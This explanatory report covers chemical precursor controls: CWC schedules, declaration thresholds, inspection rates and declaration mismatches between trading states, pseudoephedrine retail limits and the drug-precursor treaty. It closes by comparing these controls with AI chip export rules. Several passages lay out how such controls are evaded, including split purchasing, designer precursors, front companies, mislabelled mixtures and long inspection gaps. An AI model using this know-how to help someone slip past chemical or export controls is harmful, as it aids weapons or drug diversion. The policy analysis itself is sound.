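# Tracking Chemical Precursors, from Chemical Weapons Convention Schedules to Pseudoephedrine Logs, and the Lessons for AI Chips

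## Why governments track ingredients and parts

Precursor control is the body of law that governments use to monitor ordinary chemicals that can also become chemical weapons or illegal drugs. Most of these chemicals have a large legal trade. *Controlled Chemicals*, a guide from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, gives several examples. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide have served as weapons, but manufacturers also use them to make plastics and farm chemicals. Triethanolamine is an ingredient of shampoo that can also be used to make nitrogen mustard gas. Most governments allow the trade but require the people in it to report what they make, how much they sell and to whom. A ban would close useful industries to stop a handful of buyers, who could buy the chemicals freely if there were no controls.

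In the foreword to the International Narcotics Control Board's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025), the board's president, Jallal Toufiq, writes that only a small portion of the chemicals and equipment on sale goes to illicit drug making, and that this makes controls hard to design. Any system of this kind has to collect information about many innocent buyers to find a few guilty ones, and most of its alarms will be false.

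### Cold medicine and ink

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant for colds, hay fever and blocked sinuses. The US Food and Drug Administration's question-and-answer page, *Legal Requirements for the Sale and Purchase of Drug Products Containing Pseudoephedrine*, explains that it is also a common starting material for methamphetamine. That makes it a **precursor**, a chemical from which someone can make a drug or a weapon agent. If a factory lawfully makes the tablets, a pharmacy lawfully sells them, and the customer hands them to a methamphetamine laboratory, that is **diversion**, the movement of a lawfully made or sold good into a forbidden use or to a forbidden buyer. The tablets are unchanged but have reached a different **end user**, the person or company that finally uses the good, as distinct from the shops, brokers and carriers that pass it on.

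Thiodiglycol poses the same problem in industrial quantities. Makers of dyes, resins and water-based inks use it, and it is also a precursor of mustard gas. A pharmacist can ask a customer for a driving licence, but that check does not suit a plant that uses the chemical every day. The law therefore sets a **threshold**, the quantity that triggers a duty to declare, report, obtain a licence or accept inspection. A plant above the threshold files a **declaration**, a formal report of what it made, used, imported or exported. A plant below it files nothing, which spares small users paperwork but leaves officials knowing little about small quantities.

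### Three bodies of law

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans its more than 190 member states from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. It took effect on 29 April 1997, and its inspectorate, the OPCW, was established in The Hague at the same time, according to *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, a profile by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Peaceful production and trade remain legal, subject to declarations and inspections. *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out these rules for American companies. BIS handles US industry's reporting under the treaty and also runs US export controls.

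The treaty defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Under Article II, a toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Three lists, called Schedules, name the chemicals that require routine checking, and a chemical on any of them is a **scheduled chemical**. The Schedules run roughly from high risk and little lawful use to lower risk and wide lawful use. Even Schedule 1, the strictest, includes saxitoxin, which laboratories need to calibrate their tests for shellfish poisoning. Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2 and triethanolamine in Schedule 3. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the Schedules do not define chemical weapons. A drum of thiodiglycol meant for mustard gas is therefore a weapon at any quantity, and so is an unlisted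 precursor bought for the same purpose, even though unlisted chemicals escape most of the monitoring.

The equivalent treaty for drugs is the United Nations (1988) Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances, in force since 11 November 1990. Article 12 obliges governments to prevent the diversion of chemicals on two lists, Table I and Table II (UN Office on Drugs and Crime [UNODC], 1988). At the end of 2024, the tables listed 51 chemicals, and 191 states had joined the treaty. The treaty's monitor is the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent body in Vienna with 13 members elected by the UN Economic and Social Council for five-year terms (Mishra, 2026, *UN drug alert stops shipment that could have made 1.6 billion lethal*). The Board has modest powers. When a government falls short, it may ask for information and call for remedial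 measures, and if the government still does nothing, it may bring the matter to the other parties' attention.

The last paragraph of Article 12 also exempts pharmaceutical preparations, so the treaty's duties cover pseudoephedrine powder but not finished cold tablets. The INCB urges governments to control such preparations in the same way as the raw chemical, but its recommendation is not binding.

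In the United States, the tablets are covered by the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, which President Bush signed in March 2006. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) enforces the act and wrote its limits and record-keeping duties into regulations with *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006). Federal law still requires no prescription, but the product sits behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, and the buyer shows photo identification and signs a logbook. *Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act (CMEA) Overview and Requirements*, a DEA training presentation (Reed, 2025), gives the main limits: a shop may sell one person at most 3.6 grams of the active ingredient a day, and a person may knowingly buy at most 9 grams at retail in 30 days.

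The three regimes work at different scales. The CWC mostly covers states and chemical plants, the 1988 convention shipments and trading companies, and the retail law individual customers.

### The parts of a tracking system

Despite their differences, these tracking systems work in much the same way. Each needs a list, a threshold, an identified buyer, a record, a comparison of records, and a response. Each part depends on the ones before it, and the system can fail if even one part doesn't work.

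The list defines which goods are controlled. Under the 1988 convention, the INCB assesses a candidate chemical by weighing how widely lawful industry uses it and how easily both lawful and illicit makers could switch to something else. The second consideration is sensible because a control burdens lawful users little if they have an alternative. Many makers of cold remedies, for instance, reformulated their products without pseudoephedrine when the US law came in. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs then decides by a two-thirds majority. The process is deliberately slow, and the decision takes full effect only 180 days after governments receive notice of it. In March 2024 the Commission voted to add 18 chemicals, and the controls began on 3 December.

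A threshold is an amount above which a sale must be recorded, and it keeps trivial transactions out of the system. The US retail law exempts from the logbook a purchase of a single package with no more than 60 milligrams of pseudoephedrine, the one- or two-pill packet that petrol stations sell. The 3.6-gram limit is a cap, above which the sale itself is unlawful. Whether a sale exceeds either amount can depend on whether the quantity is measured per purchase, per day, per person or per household.

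That is why sellers and governments need to know who the buyer is. At a pharmacy, the seller checks the name in the logbook against the buyer's identification. In international trade in Table I chemicals, an importing government can ask for a **pre-export notification**, which the exporting country's authority sends to its counterpart before the shipment leaves. It gives the names and addresses of the exporter, the importer and, when available, the consignee. For exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to the few countries outside the CWC, US rules require an end-use certificate. Sellers may also have a **know-your-customer duty** to establish who a buyer is and what the goods are for. The intended use is much harder to establish than the identity, because a driving licence shows a customer's name and address but not what they will do with the tablets.

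Records are often the weakest part of a tracking system. The retail law requires shops to keep logbook entries for two years, and the 1988 convention sets the same minimum for invoices, manifests and other trade documents. Under the CWC, each state must declare its relevant chemicals and facilities every year, a duty that OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) restates. Members of the 1988 convention must also report to the INCB each year on seizures, unlisted chemicals and methods of diversion. For 2023, only 81 governments reported by the deadline of 30 June 2024. The number had reached 115 by November, still well short of the convention's 191 members, and only 33 had supplied any information on methods of diversion.

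A single record seldom proves much. A logbook entry for three grams of pseudoephedrine is unremarkable until someone compares it with entries from other pharmacies. Officials can also compare an exporter's declaration with the importer's and investigate any difference, known as a **transfer discrepancy**. The OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) describes how its staff monitor trade in scheduled chemicals for this kind of reason. Sellers, too, compare orders with what they would normally expect. They must report a **suspicious order**, which is one whose size, frequency, pattern or customer is sufficiently unusual. Reed gives an extraordinary quantity and an uncommon method of payment or delivery as grounds.

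Last, somebody has to act, whether a cashier who refuses a sale, an inspector who visits a plant, a customs authority that holds a shipment, or a prosecutor who charges a buyer for signing a false name. One recent case involved nearly every step. The fentanyl precursor 1-boc-4-piperidone was one of 18 chemicals added to Table I in December 2024. Mishra reports that in March 2025 authorities used the INCB's online notification system to stop three tons of it, enough by the Board's estimate to make 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl. Four months earlier, the treaty would not have required anyone to send a notice about that shipment. The INCB had opened a channel for voluntary notices about unlisted chemicals in 2022, according to UNODC, but exporting governments could choose not to send them.

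### Splitting and substitution

One of the two standard ways to get around such a system is **split purchasing**, or smurfing, which means buying a large amount through many purchases or many buyers, each below the threshold. The usual defence is an **aggregation rule**, which adds separate purchases or holdings together before comparing them with the threshold. The US daily limit includes a simple one, since the 3.6 grams apply to each purchaser regardless of the number of transactions. This stops one person from exceeding the limit over several visits, but it doesn't stop ten people from each buying three grams for the same laboratory, because the rule totals each person's purchases separately.

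Buyers can instead evade the controls through substitution, by replacing a listed ingredient with an unlisted one or turning to a supplier the controls do not reach. Some producers even make a **designer precursor**, a chemical with no known lawful use that is made to replace a controlled one. Of the 18 chemicals added to Table I in December 2024, 16 were designer precursors. Banning them costs industry nothing, so officials avoid the usual dilemma over lawful buyers. But officials have to discover a chemical before they can list it, and by then producers may have switched to a closely related one.

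Governments report incidents to one another through a platform that the INCB runs. Incidents from the year to November 2024 involved 147 different substances, of which 18 were under international control. A customs officer who knew only the international list would have failed to recognise most of these substances. The figures count substances, not tonnage, so they don't show how much of the illicit supply comes from unlisted chemicals.

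### Why AI chips enter

Advanced AI chips, which companies use to train and run artificial intelligence systems, now pose a similar problem. They have many lawful buyers around the world, but the US government wants to keep them from certain other buyers. In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for exports of the most powerful chips to China, mainly because of concern about military uses. It has since extended the controls to other countries and revised them several times. Barred buyers have still obtained chips through intermediaries, including **front companies**, which buy on behalf of a hidden customer.

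BIS decides which chips the rules cover largely by their **total processing performance (TPP)**, a measure of computing power. TPP is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits each number in the calculation takes up. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, as does one that performs 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by bit length is meant to keep designers from gaining an advantage by quoting speed at a lower precision.

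TPP is a number with a cut-off, but it works more like a list than a chemical threshold because it sorts chips into controlled and uncontrolled kinds. A chemical threshold usually measures how much of a listed substance somebody handles. The end user also matters more for chips than for chemicals. An ink factory and a weapons plant turn thiodiglycol into different products, which an inspector can in principle tell apart. A chip in a barred company's data centre may be running the same calculations as a chip in a permitted company's, so an inspector would learn very little from the hardware alone and would need to know who controls the chip and where it is.

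## Declaring and inspecting chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the CWC, a company's duties depend on which Schedule its chemical is in and how much of it the company handles. A laboratory that makes 200 grams of a nerve agent for research has to admit international inspectors, but a factory that buys 500 tonnes of triethanolamine to blend into shampoo does not have to declare itself.

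### Three lists and a catch-all

Schedule 1 contains the nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, and two natural toxins, saxitoxin and ricin. Medical researchers use ricin as a laboratory tool. Besides monitoring these chemicals, the treaty limits each member state to one tonne of them in total, permits their use only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons, and allows transfers only to other members.

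Part A of Schedule 2 lists toxic chemicals that could themselves serve as weapons, such as BZ, a nerve poison that drug makers also use as an intermediate. Part B lists mostly precursors, such as thiodiglycol and DMMP. The OPCW describes DMMP as a flame retardant for textiles and foam that is related to the precursors of certain nerve agents.

Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, including phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and triethanolamine. Members traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals in 2023, about 61 times the tonnage of Schedule 2 chemicals.

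The treaty also covers large producers of **discrete organic chemicals**, a class it defines without a list. The class includes all compounds of carbon except its oxides, its sulfides and metal carbonates, so it takes in common chemicals such as acetone and propylene glycol. The treaty covers these producers because their equipment could also be used to make chemical weapons. It sets a lower declaration threshold for compounds containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in many nerve and mustard agents, and it exempts sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons.

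### The quantities that count

The treaty's Verification Annex, printed in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, sets one threshold for declaring a site and usually a higher one for inspecting it. All quantities below are yearly.

| Class | Activity that counts | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production | 100 g in total for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals; any amount for protective work or at a state's single small-scale facility | Every declared facility |
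| Schedule 2A, starred (BZ) | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A, other | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled discrete organic chemicals | Production by synthesis | 200 tonnes across the site | 200 tonnes across the site |
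| Those with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Production by synthesis | 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes of one chemical at one plant |

The inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals, less than seven times for Schedule 3 chemicals, and the same for most unscheduled chemicals. In *Thresholds*, India's national authority (NACWC) tells companies that the tenfold ratio applies generally.

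The activities counted matter as much as the tonnages. Schedule 2 plants must count what they make, blend or use up, but Schedule 3 plants count only what they make, which is why the shampoo factory is not covered. A Schedule 2 site is open to inspection if it exceeded the limit in any of the previous three years or expects to in the next, so its owner cannot avoid inspection by cutting output for one year. For Schedule 3 sites, the look-back period is only one year.

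Mixtures need their own rule because many products contain a little of a scheduled chemical. The annex generally exempts mixtures with a low concentration, unless the chemical is so easy to recover, and its total weight so large, that the mixture poses a risk. Member states set the percentages in decisions of 2000 and 2009. A mixture with 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2B or Schedule 3 chemical needs no declaration. For Schedule 2A chemicals the limit is 1 per cent, rising to 10 per cent if the plant's yearly amount stays below the inspection threshold. An ink factory that starts with pure thiodiglycol must still count what it uses, even if the finished ink is exempt, but its customers need not count the thiodiglycol in the ink they buy.

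Treaty members may not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to the few countries outside the treaty, and stricter percentage limits apply to mixtures sold to those countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006) exempt mixtures with at most 1 per cent of a Schedule 2A chemical or 10 per cent of a Schedule 2B chemical, and consumer goods packaged for retail sale.

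### One plant's year

Suppose an American factory turns 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year into resin. This is consumption under the definitions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, because a reaction converts the thiodiglycol into another chemical. An ink maker that only blends it is processing it. In either case, 12 tonnes exceeds the Schedule 2B thresholds for both declaration and inspection.

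Early in the year the company files a declaration with BIS. It gives the site's owner and address, the plant's main activities and capacity, and the tonnes of thiodiglycol produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the previous year. It also states what the chemical was for, including the type of product and whether any of it went to another firm. A trading company, or a plant below the threshold, files a shorter report covering only imports and exports. BIS adds those figures to the national totals but does not give the OPCW the company's name.

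A Schedule 3 producer discloses less, because it reports its output in broad ranges. One range runs from 200 to 1,000 tonnes, so a plant could triple production from 300 to 900 tonnes and still report the same range.

The State Department, as the US National Authority, handles the government's dealings with the OPCW. Each government must declare the past year's activities within 90 days of the year's end, or by 31 March in a non-leap year. It must also declare what Schedule 2 and 3 plants expect to do next year, at least 60 days before that year begins. If the resin factory later plans more than it forecast, the government must declare the addition at least five days before the work starts.

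Governments may send these declarations through a secure online system or on paper. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013), revised in 2022, asks them to use white paper and never red, which does not scan properly. In its report on 2024, OPCW (2025) counted 102 states that declared past activities, 76 of them by the deadline. A separate report, OPCW (2025), found that forecasts for 2025 were more punctual, with 39 of the 41 states that had activities to declare sending at least part of their forecast on time.

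A newly declared Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold should receive its first inspection within a year. For later visits, the OPCW must give at least 48 hours' notice before the team reaches the site. Schedule 3 and unscheduled sites get 120 hours' notice. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes what happens next. British officials telephone the company as soon as the OPCW notifies them, then meet the inspectors at the airport and check their passports and equipment. A team usually has two to four members, who arrive knowing little about the plant because the declaration doesn't cover its manufacturing processes. The company briefs them for up to three hours, often shows them around, and agrees an inspection plan with them. In the United States, a Commerce Department official leads the government team that accompanies the inspectors.

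At the resin factory, the inspectors must verify that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical, that the declared quantities are right, and that no thiodiglycol has gone to a forbidden use. They can look at the delivery areas, pipes, control equipment, waste handling and the outside of the reaction vessels. To check quantities and uses, they rely heavily on records. If the factory began the year with 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol, bought 12, converted 11 and discarded half a tonne as waste, 2.5 tonnes should remain. If the storage tank held only 1.5 tonnes, the inspectors would ask the factory to explain the missing tonne.

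This check is weaker at Schedule 3 and unscheduled sites. The annex lists checking for diversion as an aim of inspections at Schedule 2 sites, but not at these. Inspectors here see records only if they and the host government agree that it would help, and they have 24 hours, compared with 96 at a Schedule 2 site.

Chemical samples provide evidence that does not depend on a company's records. The annex says inspectors "shall" take them at Schedule 2 sites, but they seldom do. Only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 involved sampling, down from 11 of 241 in 2015, and none did in 2021 or 2022. At least one of the six took place at a British site making unscheduled chemicals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). So at least 37 of the 42 Schedule 2 inspections in 2024 involved no sampling.

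The team has up to another 24 hours to write its report, and a company whose declaration proves wrong has to correct it. In the United States, Schedule 1 facilities must do so within 45 days of BIS sending its post-inspection letter. In 2024, inspectors recommended adding information to declarations after 108 of the 200 visits, and 11 visits raised issues that needed more attention. Mistakes in declarations also led to three visits to sites that were not subject to inspection. The inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", their term for a more serious doubt about compliance. This is reassuring about the sites they visited, but a state would be unlikely to declare activity it wanted to hide.

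### How the OPCW chooses a site

OPCW staff choose which Schedule 2 sites to inspect according to risk. They consider the toxicity of the chemicals and products, the amounts usually in stock, the capacity of the plant and how easily its owner could convert it to making or filling weapons. They also consider earlier inspections and must keep the exact timing of new ones unpredictable.

A computer chooses which Schedule 3 and unscheduled sites to inspect by weighted random draw. A site's chance on any one draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If one site has a weight of 4 and two others have a weight of 1 each, the first has a four-in-six chance and the others have a one-in-six chance each. Under the annex, the weights take into account a fair geographical spread and what the OPCW knows about each site, such as its chemicals and equipment. For unscheduled sites, they also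 take into account proposals from member states. No owner can count on avoiding inspection, but the weights direct more visits to the sites of greater concern.

Past inspections also affect a site's chance of being selected. Many large sites fall into several classes. Since 2014, the OPCW has had a method for counting a site inspected under one class as already inspected when it draws sites for Schedule 3 or the unscheduled class, so such a site should be selected less often.

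Countries with the largest chemical industries get the least coverage per site, however, because the convention limits how many inspections each country can receive. In one year, a state may receive no more than 20 inspections of Schedule 3 and unscheduled sites combined, or three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites in those classes, whichever is lower. A state with 40 sites can receive at most five inspections a year, enough to reach each site every eight years on average. A state with 1,000 sites can receive 20, or one per site every 50 years. The limit of 20 applies from 340 sites upwards, and beyond that point each new site reduces the others' chances of being inspected.

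The limit affects smaller countries too. Seventy British organisations declared Schedule 3 or unscheduled production in 2024. If each ran one site, Britain could receive at most six inspections, and it received six.

### How long a site waits

Using the OPCW's figures for the end of 2024, we can estimate the average wait for an inspection in each class by dividing the number of sites open to inspection by the number inspected that year.

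| Class | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share reached | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 37 years |
| Unscheduled | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 32 years |
| All | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 25 years |

These averages, based on the 2024 pace, give a fair idea of the scale, though risk assessments and weights make some sites wait much less than others. If all Schedule 3 sites had equal odds every year, about three in four would go a decade without an inspection. Yet Schedule 3 sites wait slightly longer than sites making unscheduled chemicals, which the treaty treats as the lesser concern.

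The OPCW used to inspect industry sites more often. It carried out 241 inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, about 80 in each of the two pandemic years that followed, and 196 in 2023. Even at 241 a year, the average wait across all classes would be 21 years. Inspectors have visited British companies more often than the global figures suggest. The UK government says they usually inspect Schedule 1 sites every two to three years and Schedule 2 sites every three to four, but declines to estimate an interval for the rest.

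Even rare inspections can deter a company from diverting chemicals, because it would have to falsify its books for as long as the diversion lasted, without knowing whether inspectors would come in any given year. But the deterrent is much stronger for a Schedule 2 plant, which can expect several inspections in its working life, than for a Schedule 3 plant, which may close before it is ever inspected.

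### Below the threshold

Half of all declared Schedule 2 sites handle too little for a routine inspection. A plant that uses 9 tonnes of thiodiglycol every year must declare it but is exempt from routine inspection, and a plant that uses 900 kilograms doesn't have to make a site declaration. These thresholds suit a treaty written to stop states from building arsenals, which require large and steady supplies, but they do much less to stop a group that wants a few kilograms.

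National authorities can choose to collect data on users too small to make full declarations. Britain sets no minimum for the figures it collects on Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. In 2025, 253 British organisations supplied data for the national totals, while only nine made full Schedule 2 declarations and none made a Schedule 3 declaration. British officials therefore know who many of the small users are, but the OPCW receives a national total, which would not reveal one suspicious buyer.

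Schedule 3 has a wider gap, since users do not declare their sites, however much they use. In 2023, 124 states traded Schedule 3 chemicals, but only 35 have declared a Schedule 3 site. Import and export declarations partly make up for this by showing which countries the chemicals went to.

### States without the laws

A government relies on companies for the information it declares, and companies may not report it unless the law requires them to. Article VII therefore requires members to pass laws that ban chemical weapons within their territory, penalise violations and oblige companies to report. OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) found that only 128 of the 193 members had laws covering all the initial measures on 31 July 2023. Another 33 had laws covering some of them, and 32 had none.

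Almost all members, 192 in total, had named a national authority, but Afghanistan, Jamaica and Kenya had none of the other measures in place. Only 130 states had laws that fully covered the reporting of Schedule 2 transfers, with a penalty for companies that failed to comply.

Many of the states without laws implementing the convention probably have little chemical industry, so the danger is smaller than their number suggests. Only 80 members have declared any industrial site. But the OPCW cannot easily distinguish a country with nothing to declare from one that has not checked. A buyer who wants to receive chemicals unnoticed has a reason to prefer a country that has not checked, particularly if its officials could not prosecute anyone afterwards.

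Even a detailed declaration may omit the most important facts. Since 2014 OPCW staff have questioned Syria about gaps in its declaration, and Syria has amended it 20 times, adding a weapons production facility, four research and development facilities and work on six chemical agents. Of the 26 issues the staff had raised, 19 remained open at the end of 2024. In 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a research centre in Barzah, and six years later they still lacked the information to close the matter.

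### The inspection nobody has requested

The treaty covers undeclared sites through **challenge inspections**. Any member that suspects another of a violation can demand an inspection anywhere on that member's territory. The accusing state names the site, with exact coordinates if possible, and explains its concern. The inspected state learns the location as little as 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

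The inspected state can then delay the inspectors. If it rejects the boundary that the accusing state has drawn around the site, it may propose another. It has up to 36 hours after the inspectors land to bring them to the proposed boundary, and negotiations may last another 72. If the negotiations fail, the inspected state's boundary stands, though it must enclose the whole area originally requested. Settling the boundary can therefore take up to 108 hours from landing. During that time, the inspectors can film the exits and examine departing vehicles, subject to limits on access, but they may not search people or private passenger cars. A large reactor would be hard to remove under those conditions, but documents or a small container would be easier.

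No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although Britain and some other members have held practice exercises and the OPCW trains its staff to carry one out. States are probably reluctant partly because a request is a public accusation, which would embarrass the accuser and make the accused look innocent if inspectors found nothing. The accuser may also have to reveal intelligence to justify its request. The possibility of an inspection may deter some cheating, but because no state has requested one in nearly three decades, a state planning a secret programme has little reason to expect one.

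### Chemicals on no list

The ban does not depend on the Schedules, which is a good reply to the complaint that they leave too much out. Article II defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, and this definition, known as the **general-purpose criterion**, applies to any toxic chemical or precursor, listed or not. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. No threshold applies, and mixing the chemical with something harmless does not make it lawful.

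The requirement that the type and quantity fit the stated purpose is useful because intent is hard to prove. A pest-control firm may say that it keeps a poison to kill rats, but that is hard to believe if the stock would last a century. The requirement also covers new agents before they are listed. Members did not amend the Schedules until 2019, but before then a newly invented agent could already be illegal without being listed.

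Inspectors cannot use the criterion to decide where to look. Routine declarations and visits still follow the Schedules and thresholds, so an unlisted precursor in a small workshop is likely to come to light only through a tip, a police investigation, an alert supplier or a challenge inspection, which no state has yet requested. A court also cannot punish a private buyer under the criterion unless national law supports it. In July 2023, 143 members had fully adopted the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon in their legislation. In the other 50, a prosecutor who found someone hoarding an unlisted chemical for an attack might have had to charge them with something else.

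## Comparing importers' and exporters' declarations

Inspectors can check what a plant does with a listed chemical, but they lose sight of it once the plant sells it abroad. To check trade between member states, the OPCW compares the exporting government's declaration with the importing government's. Both should report the same chemical in the same quantity. If Belgium declares that it sent 50 tonnes of triethanolamine to Chile, and Chile declares only 10, either somebody made a mistake or 40 tonnes went somewhere else. If one government leaves out a shipment, the comparison will reveal it unless the other leaves it out too.

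### What members may trade

When one member transfers a Schedule 1 chemical to another, both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days beforehand, much as exporting countries send notices before shipping drug precursors. The only exception is for 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use, for which they may give notice as late as the day of transfer. The receiving member may not pass the chemical on to a third country. After the year ends, both governments also declare each transfer separately, with the quantity, recipient and purpose. The OPCW should therefore receive four records of every shipment. According to OPCW (2025), members declared 29 such transfers for 2023, and in 28 cases both sides had notified and declared them. In the other case, only the receiving state had done so.

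Members can trade Schedule 2 chemicals with each other without advance notice. The ban on trading them with non-members took effect on 29 April 2000.

Countries may export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members, but the importing country's government must first issue an end-use certificate. As OPCW staff explain in a chapter on the treaty's trade rules, the certificate states the type and quantity of the chemical, its end use, and the names and addresses of the end users. The importing government also promises in the certificate that nobody will use the chemical for a weapon or send it on to another country. If the importer is a trading company, it must name its customers before the exporting government authorises the sale.

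Seven OPCW members declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-members in 2023. Non-members file no declarations, so the OPCW has only the exporter's figure for this trade, and the exporting government does not have to send the OPCW the certificate. The OPCW therefore cannot compare declarations for the countries where a second figure would be most useful.

### From national totals to a letter

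For Schedules 2 and 3, each government declares a yearly total for each chemical and partner country, without listing shipments or companies. The thresholds apply to the country as a whole, so a government must report its exports of a Schedule 3 chemical if they exceed 30 tonnes in total, even if no single company exported that much. It must then name every country that received some, although it may enter a small amount as "<30 tonnes".

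The OPCW pairs each declared export figure with the matching import figure and writes to both governments if the two differ by more than 1 tonne for a Schedule 2B chemical or 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), a short guide from a Washington research institute, distinguishes cases where one government has declared nothing from cases where both have declared the trade but their figures are too far apart.

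The letters go out in the summer. Each government sees only its own mismatches, in a table that gives the chemical, the two countries and the two quantities, with a blank where one side declared nothing. Every mismatch has a code, which officials can quote in an ordinary email without revealing confidential figures. The OPCW advises governments to check their own declarations for errors, compare them with customs or licensing data, ask the companies to recheck their books, and then contact the other government.

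Governments reply on a standard spreadsheet, choosing a cause of the discrepancy from a menu and giving a corrected quantity if they have one. If the cause is a typing error or a wrongly identified chemical, the reply also amends the declaration. A government that has checked its figures and found nothing wrong can choose "not identified".

The OPCW can stop treating a mismatch as a discrepancy before anyone has fully explained it, as an example in its *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* shows. State A declares that it exported 55 tonnes of one Schedule 3 chemical to state B, which declares 20 tonnes. The gap is 35 tonnes, so the OPCW writes to both. State A then discovers that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different Schedule 3 chemical and corrects its figure to 35. The remaining gap of 15 tonnes is below the threshold, so the OPCW no longer treats it as a discrepancy.

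The OPCW also has little power to make governments answer. Its executive council urges members to respond to most questions about their declarations within 90 days, but this target does not cover mismatches with another state's declarations. *MATCH 2.0*, a later Stimson Center report by Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues (2025), points out that the treaty does not explicitly require governments to resolve these mismatches.

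### A gap made by small exporters

Many governments collect trade figures only from companies whose own trade exceeds the treaty threshold. This seems consistent with the treaty, but it makes national totals too low. Suppose three companies in state A sell thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2B chemical, to one ink maker in state B. State A requires a company to report its exports only if they reach 1 tonne a year.

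| Exporter in state A | Shipped | Reported to state A's government |
|---|---|---|
| First company | 1.2 tonnes | 1.2 tonnes |
| Second company | 0.8 tonnes | Nothing |
| Third company | 0.6 tonnes | Nothing |
| Total | 2.6 tonnes | 1.2 tonnes |

The ink maker has bought 2.6 tonnes, so it must report its purchase even if state B has the same rule. State A declares 1.2 tonnes and state B declares 2.6, so the OPCW asks both about the 1.4-tonne difference, although nobody has lied or broken a national law. The two totals come from an example in the OPCW's guidance, but the division among the companies is invented.

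State A's officials will probably start with the company they know about, and its books will be correct. To find the other two companies, they need customs records or help from state B, which can ask the ink maker for the names of its suppliers. If the officials find these companies, they can choose "use of national low-weight thresholds" on the form and need not amend their declaration. The same gap is likely to reappear the next year unless state A changes its reporting rule.

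The comparison worked here because the buyer was large enough to report. If the chemical had gone to several small buyers in state B, both governments' totals could have been too low, and the OPCW might have seen no gap between them.

Tightening the rules in only one country doesn't help much either. The Stimson Center's *Reconciling Discrepancies in the International Trade of Dual-use Chemicals* (2023) examined the laws of more than 30 countries with a significant trade in these chemicals. Most used the treaty thresholds for company reports, but Germany required reports of Schedule 3 trade above 1 ton and Canada required them for any amount. Their totals are more accurate as a result, but disagree with the less complete totals of their trading partners.

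### Which mismatches could hide diversion

Most of the causes the OPCW lists for mismatches are mundane. Companies report litres instead of kilograms, or read "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes because their country uses a comma as the decimal mark. They also confuse dimethyl phosphite with diethyl phosphite. These mistakes are usually easy to recognise, since one figure may be a thousand times the other, or two mismatches may involve the same quantity and countries but different chemicals. Invoices and shipping documents can then show which declaration is correct.

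Mixtures cause many of the harder cases. A company may report the weight of the whole mixture instead of the scheduled chemical in it, or not realise that the product contains one. Governments also apply different concentration limits. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporting state counts mixtures with more than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2B chemical, while the importing state uses the agreed limit of 30 per cent. The exporter declares 25.8 tonnes and the importer 21, though both are following the rules. Registry numbers can also cause mismatches. One common flame retardant is a mixture of two Schedule 2B chemicals and has its own number. If the exporter declares 58 tonnes of the mixture, and the importer declares 22.6 tonnes of one ingredient and 35.4 of the other, the OPCW records three mismatches even though the totals are the same.

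The main risk with mixtures is that a company could keep a controlled chemical out of the declarations by describing it as a weaker mixture or an unlisted product. If only the importer or the exporter does this, the totals will differ. If both do, neither government will count the chemical, and only a laboratory test or a close look at the papers is likely to reveal it.

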